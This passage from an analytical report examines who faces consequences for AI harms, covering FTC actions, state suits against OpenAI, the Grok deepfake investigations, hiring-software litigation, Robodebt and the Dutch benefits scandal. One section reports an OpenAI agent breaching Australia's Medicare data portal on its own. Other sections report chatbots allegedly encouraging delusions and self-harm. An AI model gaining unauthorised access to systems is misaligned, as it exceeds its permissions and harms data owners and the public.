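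According to the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, a company that supplies the means of deception can be liable in at least three situations: it provides the deceptive material, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to deceive. The commissioners found none of these in the complaint. Rytr's customers wrote the reviews, and an honest customer could use the tool for a first draft. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew of any false review, or even that anyone had published one. Ferguson had argued in dissent that the complaint's theory of liability would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and typewriters.

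The comparison with pencils is loose, because Rytr had built a feature specifically for reviews, and it added invented details about products the writer may never have used. The objection about knowledge is stronger, and it resembles the reasoning the Supreme Court used in 2026 to overturn the verdict against the internet provider Cox. No court has decided which side was right, because Rytr agreed both to the settlement and to its cancellation.

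The FTC could still use the theory against a developer that had reason to know its customers were deceiving people. The commissioners also wrote that those who use AI to break the law, or who lie about what their AI can do (AI washing), should be held accountable. That policy leaves out most developers who describe their products honestly, even if the products turn out to be harmful.

### The complaint against Snap

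Only one of the 16 matters concerns harm from a large company's system, and it has not led to a public lawsuit. Snap added a chatbot called My AI to its messaging app Snapchat in 2023. On 16 January 2025, four days before the change of president, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about the chatbot's alleged risks and harms to young users to the Justice Department.

The complaint is secret. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) said only that investigators had found reason to believe Snap was violating the law or about to. Two commissioners objected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025). One of them, Ferguson, said in the *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that he had taken no part in the "farcical closed meeting" that approved the referral.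 Neither agency appears to have filed the complaint in court since.

Without the complaint, nobody outside the government can tell whether the FTC had a weak case or its new leaders dropped a strong one. The investigation grew out of a check on whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement over earlier violations. A developer with no earlier settlement would not have faced that check.

### Letters to platforms

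In May 2026, the FTC sent letters about the Take It Down Act to large platforms and "nudify" sites. It only reminded the large platforms of their duties, but it warned the nudify sites that it had "reason to believe" they were covered platforms that had failed to comply, because they gave victims no way to request removal. These warnings were not formal findings of a violation.

The large platforms may have received milder letters because they already had working removal systems, so the difference is weak evidence of favouritism. Four months later, the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the 48-hour deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It does not appear to have announced a penalty against any platform by then.

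Criminal enforcement had gone further. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September a judge sentenced James Strahler, the first user convicted under the Act, whose case Cole described.

The lack of a penalty against a platform in 2026 does not yet show that the FTC is reluctant to impose one. The ban on publishing images took effect a year before the platforms' duties did, and Strahler's sentence came about 16 months after the ban. If the first penalty against a platform took as long after those duties began, it would come in September 2027.

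### Nine states against OpenAI

State attorneys general have sued OpenAI, the best-known AI developer. Florida filed a civil suit in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

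These suits allege both that a large company's system caused harm and that the company, OpenAI, misled the public about it. The federal cases mostly treat these two kinds of wrong separately. If the states can show that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading, they do not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted a user to be harmed. Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI faces a much harder problem of proof.

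The suits are still only filings, and the states' allegations are untested. But the suits show that state officials will take on a very large developer without waiting for the federal government. The forecast about institutions predicted this, including the choice of a company that voters would recognize. A settlement with mild terms would also fit that forecast's account of elected officials, so the terms will matter more than the number of states suing.

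### Private suits

OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. These plaintiffs have a harder task than the states in one respect, because someone who sues over a death normally has to prove that the chatbot helped cause it. The company can point instead to the deceased's illness, family troubles or decisions.

Megan Garcia brought one of the earliest such cases. She sued Character AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, for negligence after her son grew attached to one of them and died by suicide. Character AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide how much responsibility a developer bears for what its chatbot says to a vulnerable teenager. This fits Galanter's prediction that repeat players, such as companies that face many similar lawsuits, will settle cases that could set an unfavorable precedent.

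Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to by far the largest payment, $1.5 billion, which is more than 7,000 times what DoNotPay paid. It settled claims that the company had downloaded pirated books, and did not concern a chatbot's conversations. The Rio Times (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

Copyright law made the authors' case unusually strong. The owner of a registered copyright can claim damages without proving financial loss, normally at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic had copied about half a million of the books in the case, and lawyers could match the titles against its files. At the maximum rate, the company could have owed about $75 billion. The judge had already ruled that training AI on books could be fair use, but that this did not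 excuse building a library of pirated copies.

People hurt by a chatbot's advice or rejected by a hiring program rarely have those advantages. Each person has to show what happened to them and how much it harmed them. The settlement shows that private lawyers can make a leading developer pay a very large sum, but it is a poor guide to what other victims can expect.

### A breach with no malicious user

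In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government then began planning tighter rules for AI. The article does not report any penalty against OpenAI.

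If a person had used the agent to break in, police would have had a suspect with an account and a record of typed instructions. But nobody had set out to attack the portal, and hacking offences generally require someone to intend the unauthorised access, so they are hard to apply here. The argument from blame doesn't clearly identify anyone either, except perhaps staff at OpenAI if they had ignored a known risk.

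The delay also shows how much enforcers can depend on developers. The Australian government did not know for about three months that there was anything to investigate. If the agent had taken nothing and left no obvious trace, officials might never have found out. New legislation could require developers to report such breaches quickly, but it would normally cover only later breaches.

### What usually follows an AI incident

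Individual cases cannot show how often a harmful AI system leads to any consequence. Two studies examined this question using public databases of AI incidents.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mainly from news stories. Since 2023 the editors have marked reports that contain a public response to an incident, and they had done so for 48 of the 962 incidents. The researchers expected incidents with a known company behind them to draw more responses, but found that they drew fewer.

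| Who was behind the incident | Share of all 962 incidents | Share of the 48 with a response |
|---|---|---|
| One known organisation that both built and ran the system | 45% | 33% |
| Nobody identified | 9.4% | 29% |

Based on these percentages, roughly 4% of incidents with one known organisation drew a response, compared with about 15% of those where nobody was identified. About 80% of the incidents where nobody was identified involved deepfakes.

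However, a response in this database is not a sanction. The editors meant to record official statements by the companies responsible, but only five of the 163 reports they marked as responses met that definition. Many of the others described what parents, victims or legislators did. For example, after students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nudes of classmates, parents organised meetings and politicians called for new laws. The police investigated but could not recover any of the images. The study shows that anonymous deepfakes provoke a public reaction, but it does not show that anyone was punished for them.

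When nobody can find the culprit, people demand new laws, and the resulting bans on fake intimate images mostly target users. Incidents at large technology companies led to fewer calls for new laws. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, for example, the company published a blog post promising to learn from it. But some organisations were held to account. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, users were harmed by a system that one organisation had built and run. The authorities took action against the organisation in three of those seven, partly under existing trade and data laws.

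Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, come closer to measuring enforcement. They classified what happened after 1,060 incidents in another database, AIAAIC. In 51% of the incidents, whoever was responsible made a public statement, which could be an apology or a flat denial. Investigations followed 34% of the incidents, and legal action followed 17%.

Only 15% of incidents led to a penalty or compensation for the victims. Penalties followed 11% of incidents and compensation followed 6%, with a few incidents leading to both. Regulators and other government bodies imposed nearly all the penalties, while AI companies paid most of the compensation. The amounts varied enormously. A court in Milan ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 over its autocomplete suggestions, while Facebook paid $5 billion over the misuse of its users' data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

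The 11% includes penalties against both individuals and companies, so it does not show whether users or institutions were more likely to face one. For example, the arrest of a Massachusetts man for using AI to make fake nudes and impersonate a victim counts the same as a company's fine for misusing facial recognition.

Xiao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to classify most of the incidents. Its labels matched those of human coders 87% of the time on what had happened and 79% of the time on who had done it. Even a small error rate can distort the count of a rare outcome such as compensation, which they found in 65 incidents. If the model had wrongly labeled 3% of the incidents without compensation as having it, about 30 of those 65 would be false.

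### The limits of news reports

Both databases depend on news coverage, which favors surprising or controversial events, so a Tesla crash is far more likely to appear in them than a hiring program's rejection of an applicant. The AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on reports in English, and a handful of people submitted hundreds of them. Richards and colleagues warn that it does not represent AI harm as a whole.

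This could bias the results in either direction. Publicity tends to attract regulators and lawyers, and harms that nobody has noticed cannot lead to a fine, so the share of all AI harms that end in a remedy is probably well below 15%. But companies often settle privately, and lawsuits can last for years after reporters lose interest. One frequent contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles once new ones added nothing, so a penalty imposed much later could easily be missing.

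The same problem affects comparisons between users and institutions. The victim of a fake nude in a school can tell a reporter, while the Medicare breach would have been missing from any news database for its first three months. If news reports miss more of the harm that institutions do than of the harm that users do, the databases will make institutions look more accountable than they are.

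## Users and company in the Grok image scandal

In most of the records so far, the users and the companies did different things. The Grok scandal allows a closer comparison because police have arrested users over images they made with Grok, and regulators are investigating the company that makes it.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, owns Grok and built it into his social network, X. Grok's image generation and editing tools became available to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). If a user then gave Grok a stranger's photograph and a few words of instruction, it would undress the person in the picture, and it did the same with photographs of children.

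In January xAI announced technical restrictions, but in June WIRED still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI took down the links WIRED had found.

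### How many images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It counted the sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced over 11 days around the new year. From this, it estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images, of which roughly 23,000 appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated 1.8 million sexualised images over nine days.

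Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the estimate is too uncertain to support "at least". It is based on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and judging a person's age from a picture adds more error. The campaign group also counted people in swimwear as sexualised and did not look at users' instructions, so its total of three million does not show how many images were illegal. Even if only 1% were, that would be 30,000 illegal images in 11 days.

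### Arrests, and a suit against a user

The dates below come from Techdirt, a technology news site, and from an update by the UK regulator Ofcom (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened to users |
|---|---|
| January | Musk warns that people who make illegal images with Grok will "suffer consequences" |
| 6 February | Creating an intimate image of someone without consent, or asking for one, becomes a crime in the UK |
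| February | xAI reports images of a girl from Wyoming to the US clearing house for child abuse material, according to her lawsuit |
| July | xAI says its reports have led to at least 244 arrests, and sues Terry Harwood, a user whom police had already arrested |

xAI gave the arrest figure in its complaint against Harwood. It said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent the clearing house 73,604 reports, which makes about one arrest for every 300 reports. The chance of arrest for a reported user is probably higher than that, since several reports can concern one person and police can take months to act. The company had an interest in looking strict, and not all the reports necessarily concerned images that Grok had made. Even so, the numbers support the forecast about users better than the federal image cases described earlier, none of which began with an AI company's records.

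A provider can also hinder an investigation. The plaintiff from Wyoming alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images from a photograph of her at age 11. According to the lawsuit, xAI's report included only the original photograph, and the company did not respond when police asked for the generated images and for internet address data that would have quickly identified the stepfather.

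xAI's case against Harwood rests on its terms of service, which forbid sexual images of children and of real people. They also contain an indemnity clause, and xAI wants the court to make Harwood cover what it loses in lawsuits brought by Harwood's victims. Writing such a clause in advance is typical of Galanter's repeat players. One person is unlikely to be able to pay for litigation on that scale, so xAI would gain more from a ruling that the clause is valid than from Harwood's money. Techdirt's Mike Masnick has long argued that users should be liable instead of platforms, but could not recall a platform suing its own user for using its tools.

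### The cases against the company

| Opened | Who | Possible penalties | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | Paris prosecutors | Prison for individuals, and fines | Investigating judges in charge since May |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Open in October, with no provisional finding |
| 26 January | European Commission | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Open in December |
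| February | UK and Irish data protection regulators | Fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover | Open in May |
| Early 2026 | Private plaintiffs | Damages | Pending in July |
| 23 November | Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | Civil penalties and court orders | Newly filed |

The French case is the only one in the table that could send anyone to prison. Two members of parliament complained about Grok on 2 January, and prosecutors added the images to an existing investigation of X. itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* reports that the deepfake offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026).

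Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. In May the prosecutors asked judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains that judges can issue a warrant with the same effect if someone fails to appear. Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in late August Johanna Brousse, who runs the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for that step in a forthcoming book. The difficulty of reaching defendants abroad, which usually protects users, may be protecting an executive in this case.

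Virginia and Oregon rely on consumer-protection law. Virginia alleges that the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users for Grok and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. SpaceX's AI subsidiary, which now runs Grok, replied that it had promptly tightened protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It said people who try to make such material should be "prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law".

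In that reply, a defendant is making the argument from blame. But Vergnolle cites a press report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If the states can prove that the company's managers removed safeguards to attract users, those managers will resemble the hypothetical ones who rejected a filter because of its cost.

### Speed, severity and proof

Officials quickly opened cases against the company. By 12 January, Paris prosecutors and Ofcom were investigating it, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes the blocks as temporary. A government can impose a temporary block without first proving that the company broke a particular duty, which is probably why the blocks came months before any fine could.

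But none of the authorities in the table had announced a penalty over the images by early December. Police had begun arresting users months earlier, although an arrest is a step in an investigation, more like the search of X's office than a fine. The 244 arrests are not convictions, and xAI's figures don't show how many people prosecutors charged.

An arrest is still much harder on a person than an open investigation is on a large company. The suspect may lose their liberty, devices and perhaps their job before any trial. SpaceX, by contrast, prepared to sell shares to the public while the investigations continued, and told investors that the legal risks linked to Grok exceeded €460 million, according to Clubic. Users also face harsher penalties if convicted. Austin Pittman, a defendant in Ohio, was sentenced to 14 years.

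Prosecutors must prove a user's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while regulators and state attorneys general usually have a lower standard of proof. The case against a user can still be easier to prove, because the image and the typed request may provide most of the evidence needed. Ofcom, by contrast, has to show that X's risk assessment was not "suitable and sufficient" or that its precautions were not proportionate, which requires internal documents and a judgment about what X should have done.

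French prosecutors have the hardest task, since they must meet the criminal standard of proof and may have to show what executives intended. Le Monde has reported that the prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. Musk publicly asked Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and called the result "perfect". But he had obviously consented to that picture, so it is weak evidence that he wanted illegal ones.

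### Why the company's cases take longer

Part of the delay comes from the right to reply. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator must publish provisional findings and consider X's response before it decides. The European Commission must let a company examine the case file and answer in writing. Criminal defendants have similar protections, but most apply after arrest.

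The Commission has been slow in other cases too. It took two years to reach its first fine against X, over matters unrelated to Grok. On 3 December, it announced preliminary findings against Meta on scam advertisements, more than two and a half years after that case began (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At the pace of the first X case, a decision on Grok would come in January 2028, so ten months without one is poor evidence of favouritism.

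Ofcom has finished simpler cases. In September it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer a formal request for information (Ofcom, 2026). Anyone can discover a missing age check by visiting the site. The provider was probably also much smaller than X, so the fine does not show whether large companies are harder for Ofcom to punish or only complicated breaches are.

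The law also treats the same picture differently depending on where Grok made it. The UK's Online Safety Act covers images that users share on X. It does not generally cover what a chatbot creates for one person, unless the result is pornographic or the chatbot searched the internet to produce it. Ofcom said in February that it therefore could not investigate illegal images created by the separate Grok service. From 6 February, though, a user who asked that service for an intimate image of a colleague would have been committing a crime. The data protection investigation can partly fill this gap, because it covers xAI as well as X and examines how the company developed Grok.

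A company can also end part of a case by changing its product, whereas someone who deletes an illegal image has still committed the offence of making it. Ofcom discovered that some accounts without verified ages could still see pornography on X. After X fixed this, Ofcom dropped that part of the investigation in October without making any finding, to concentrate on illegal content.

Ofcom's emergency powers are limited. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, explained in *Online Safety Act*, an October letter to Parliament, that Ofcom can ask a court to restrict a service only while a breach is continuing. Even a temporary order requires about as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggested that legislators consider letting Ofcom order urgent changes itself.

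The Commission decided against immediate measures when it opened its case because X had repeatedly tried to fix the problem, according to heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. That decision became harder to justify after WIRED's findings in June. Tests by Reuters also found that Grok would still sexualise people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

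### Pressure from Washington

A less innocent possible reason for delay is fear of the US government. Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the first fine against X, €120 million in December 2025, was for misleading blue checkmarks and poor access to advertising data. X is challenging the fine in court. On 24 September 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X, and accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach".

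*EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that this was the department's second intervention for a Musk company in three months, after one in a pollution suit over gas turbines that power an xAI data centre. A spokesperson said the Commission would defend the fine and did not expect the case to affect trade talks with Washington.

No public evidence shows that this pressure has changed the Grok case. The Commission opened it seven weeks after a fine that had angered Washington, and it has since acted against Meta, another large American company. But officials who fear a political fight may gather more evidence than they need or put off a decision, and outsiders could not easily tell that from ordinary care. There would be more reason to suspect political delay if the Grok case took much longer than the first X case, which took two years.

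### What X left out of its risk reports

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the serious risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, although Grok was part of how people used X.

Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that each of Grok's three versions is either part of X or a "related system", so X's reports should have covered it. X might answer that Grok is a separate product from a different company, and no court has ruled on Vergnolle's reading. The reports could not be expected to describe tools that did not yet exist, but Grok itself had been on X since 2023.

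The reports did discuss child abuse material. One called it a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that X's controls were managing the risk, and rated its spread a "low risk item". Vergnolle found that the reports treated child protection mostly as a matter of checking ages and keeping minors away from unsuitable content. Those measures would not protect a child whose photograph someone else uploads.

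X decided for itself which parts of its service to examine, unlike a factory whose water permit specifies which discharges it must measure. X left Grok out, so the Commission had no assessment to check against the evidence. That omission may now count against X. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) shows that officials are examining whether X should have sent them a special risk report before adding Grok's features. Platforms must send this report when a new feature has a critical impact on their risks, and they are the first to judge whether it does.

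Ofcom, the British regulator, explained in a freedom-of-information response, *Enforcement action against X Twitter under the Online Safety Act*, that companies must complete a risk assessment but need not submit it unless Ofcom formally asks.

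## Employers, insurers and public agencies that use AI on people

Anyone who opened X in January 2026 could see what Grok was producing. Mistakes by organizations that use AI on people are usually much harder to see, since a rejected applicant may never suspect the software. The forecast that enforcement will mainly target individual users relies heavily on this kind of harm staying hidden.

### What one rejection reveals

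Suppose a screening tool passes 40% of applicants under 40 and 30% of older ones. An older applicant who fails learns almost nothing about whether the tool favors younger people, because it rejects most people in both groups. Comparing results with other applicants would not help much. Even with results for 100 people from each group, a gap of ten percentage points or more would appear by chance about one time in seven if the tool treated both groups alike. With 1,000 people from each group, that would happen less than once in 100,000 times. Normally only the employer and its software supplier have that many results.

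Insurance is a little different, because patients at least know that the insurer refused to pay. In 2023 families of elderly patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the insurer used those estimates to stop paying for nursing care too early. They also allege that patients won about nine in ten appeals, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed.

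If 0.2% of refused patients appeal and 90% of appeals succeed, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The 9,980 patients who did not appeal may have had weaker cases, so the 90% success rate does not show how many of them the insurer wrongly refused. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed much of the suit but let the breach of contract claims continue.

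### Four settlements

Some private deployers and their suppliers have faced consequences. The table lists four well-known US cases, which are not a representative sample. All four were settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

| Company | Allegation | How the problem came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | Facial recognition wrongly flagged thousands of customers as likely shoplifters, and staff followed or searched some of them | Reuters reported on the cameras in 2020 | Five-year ban on using the technology for security, and no fine (FTC, December 2023) |
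| iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company | Software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over | A rejected applicant reapplied with a later birth date and got an interview | $365,000 (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, August 2023) |
| SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants | Scores put Black and Hispanic people with housing vouchers at a disadvantage | An email told an applicant that a screening service had turned her down | $2.275 million and limits on the scores (class action, November 2024) |
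| Earnest, a student-loan company | Lending models put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and the company had not tested for this | State investigation | $2.5 million (Massachusetts attorney general, July 2025) |

The three payments add up to about $5.1 million, roughly a tenth of the judgment against Growth Cave, which sold a business scheme with "AI software". iTutorGroup's payment was for more than 200 applicants, an average of at most about $1,800 each. Rite Aid was bankrupt when it settled, which may explain why it paid nothing.

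The iTutorGroup applicant ran a simple experiment, changing only the birth date on the application. It worked because the software applied a fixed age limit. A model that had learned from past hiring to prefer younger people might respond to dozens of details, such as graduation dates and old job titles, so changing the birth date alone might make no difference.

The case against SafeRent, which sold tenant-screening scores used by many landlords, began when Mary Louis received notice that a landlord had rejected her because of a screening report. US law requires landlords to give this notice, and from it she knew what kind of company to challenge. Her lawyers won money from SafeRent. When thousands of organizations buy the same software, one suit against the supplier can achieve more than a suit against any one of them.

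Federal agencies have become less likely to bring cases like the one against Earnest. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give low priority to cases in which a practice disproportionately harms a group but there is no proof of intent. The order did not bind states, and Massachusetts settled with Earnest under its own powers three months later.

### Workday's 15,000 applicants

Surveys suggest that more than 80% of US employers use AI in hiring, but few applicants have sued over it. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites experts who say that many applicants do not know when an employer uses AI and that suing over new technology is complicated.

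The largest test is a suit that Derek Mobley brought in 2023 against Workday, which sells hiring software. Mobley alleges that companies using Workday's screening tools rejected him more than 100 times, according to HR Dive (2026). Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions. The court agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, but Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that it could still count as the employers' agent, because they had plausibly handed it part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

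Job applicants suing Workday have won most of the important rulings so far. In May 2025 the court let people aged 40 or over join a nationwide age discrimination claim (Bloomberg Law, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin held that federal law protects applicants, as well as employees, from practices that disproportionately harm older people. In June she let applicants from other states use California law because Workday allegedly violated that law from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of illness. These rulings let the applicants pursue their claims but don't decide whether the claims are true.

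More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday, and the company is trying to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November. People belong to the group only if Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and the company argues that there is "no evidence" this happened to the overwhelming majority. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and unanswered applications from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

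If Workday's count is right, fewer than one in five of those employers were using the features. That helps its defence, but it also shows how little applicants can tell from outside about whether an employer uses them. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data their lawyers obtained did not include it.

Judge Lin will hear the dispute on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, each of the 15,000 would have to sue alone, and few lawyers could afford to take such cases. Even the group's lawyers have struggled. In January 2026 they disputed the judge's accusation of unreasonable delay and said they were in talks with other lawyers, including the AARP Foundation, about joining the case (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026)).

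Another California suit alleges that Eightfold AI compiled reports on job applicants without their knowledge or consent, using unverified information from third parties, and ranked them by "likelihood of success", HR Dive reports. Because the suit challenges the secrecy, the applicants would not necessarily have to show that the rankings were biased.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

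New York City tried to expose hiring bias through Local Law 144. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated tools to commission an independent *bias audit* every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the invented example above, the ratio for older applicants would be 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75.

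A New York audit would not have to include that ratio, though, because the law covers only sex, race and ethnicity. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether New York City's bias audit law (Local Law 144) applies to them. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found published bias audits from only 18. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other 373 broke the law or did not use a tool it covers.

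The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

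Nobody has confirmed those 17, and one company could account for several. But the comparison probably understates what the city missed. Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. The comparison therefore left out companies that ignored the law completely.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. In 2024 it told Columbia News Service that it had received none (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*). Even applicants who suspect the software may not reach the right office. When the state's auditors called the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. In one test, the city told the caller to complain to the employer.

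The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to direct complaints properly and use more technical expertise. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. It cited limited resources and said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because the department had hardly looked for violations.

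An employer can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for a year could cost about $547,000.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection got new leaders in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes their early priorities as hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. Both are much easier to spot than bias in a hiring tool.

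### Robodebt

Government agencies often have more power over people than employers do, because a benefits claimant cannot apply to a different government. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it shows who bears the consequences when an automated public system fails.

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported with their annual tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a total for the year or for a period of employment, which the agency often spread evenly across the fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in half a year and claimed benefits while out of work for the other half, this averaging showed A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, so the person appeared to have hidden income while on benefits. The agency could then demand repayment unless the person found payslips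 that were sometimes years old.

The Australian government unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 claimants and collected A$751 million of it. The claimants therefore suffered the first penalties, although they had not broken the law.

The government also used its advantages as a repeat litigant. When some tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, it did not appeal, so the question did not reach a court that could have set a precedent. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, officials recalculated her debt as zero. The government conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, that November.

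| Date | Who faced consequences | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | The government | It refunded the money and agreed to pay A$112 million more to settle a class action |
| July 2023 | Ministers and officials | A public inquiry condemned the scheme and referred some people for possible civil or criminal action |
| September 2024 | Twelve current and former officials | An investigation found 97 breaches of the public service's code of conduct |
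| February 2025 | Six people the inquiry had referred | The anti-corruption commission agreed to investigate them, reversing its earlier decision |
| September 2025 | The government | It agreed to pay claimants another A$475 million, subject to court approval |

The twelve officials included two former department heads. Those still in the public service received penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions, but the service could not punish those who had left. The inquiry also found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme began and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected.

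The government paid far more than any private deployer in the earlier table. Claimants could organise because each had a letter demanding a specific sum, even if they did not know at first the calculation was unlawful. But taxpayers funded the settlements, and officials faced discipline only years after claimants had begun repaying debts they did not owe.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

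The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters between the mid-2000s and 2019. It could make parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which left some families with debts of tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past cases to choose which claims its staff should check. One of its risk indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The strict repayment rules and the officials who applied them caused much of the damage, but the model helped determine whose claims got the closest scrutiny. Parents could not see their risk scores or compare them with anyone else's.

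A junior finance minister resigned over the scandal in December 2019, and the whole cabinet followed in January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later, stayed in office until 2024 and then became head of NATO.

Criminal law had less effect. In January 2021 prosecutors declined to open an investigation, saying that the tax authority was immune from prosecution as part of the state and that they saw no sign of crimes by individual officials.

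The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its discriminatory use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a secret list of suspected fraudsters. These fines moved money from one part of the state to another. The government also promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and the two fines together would have covered that minimum for only 215 parents.

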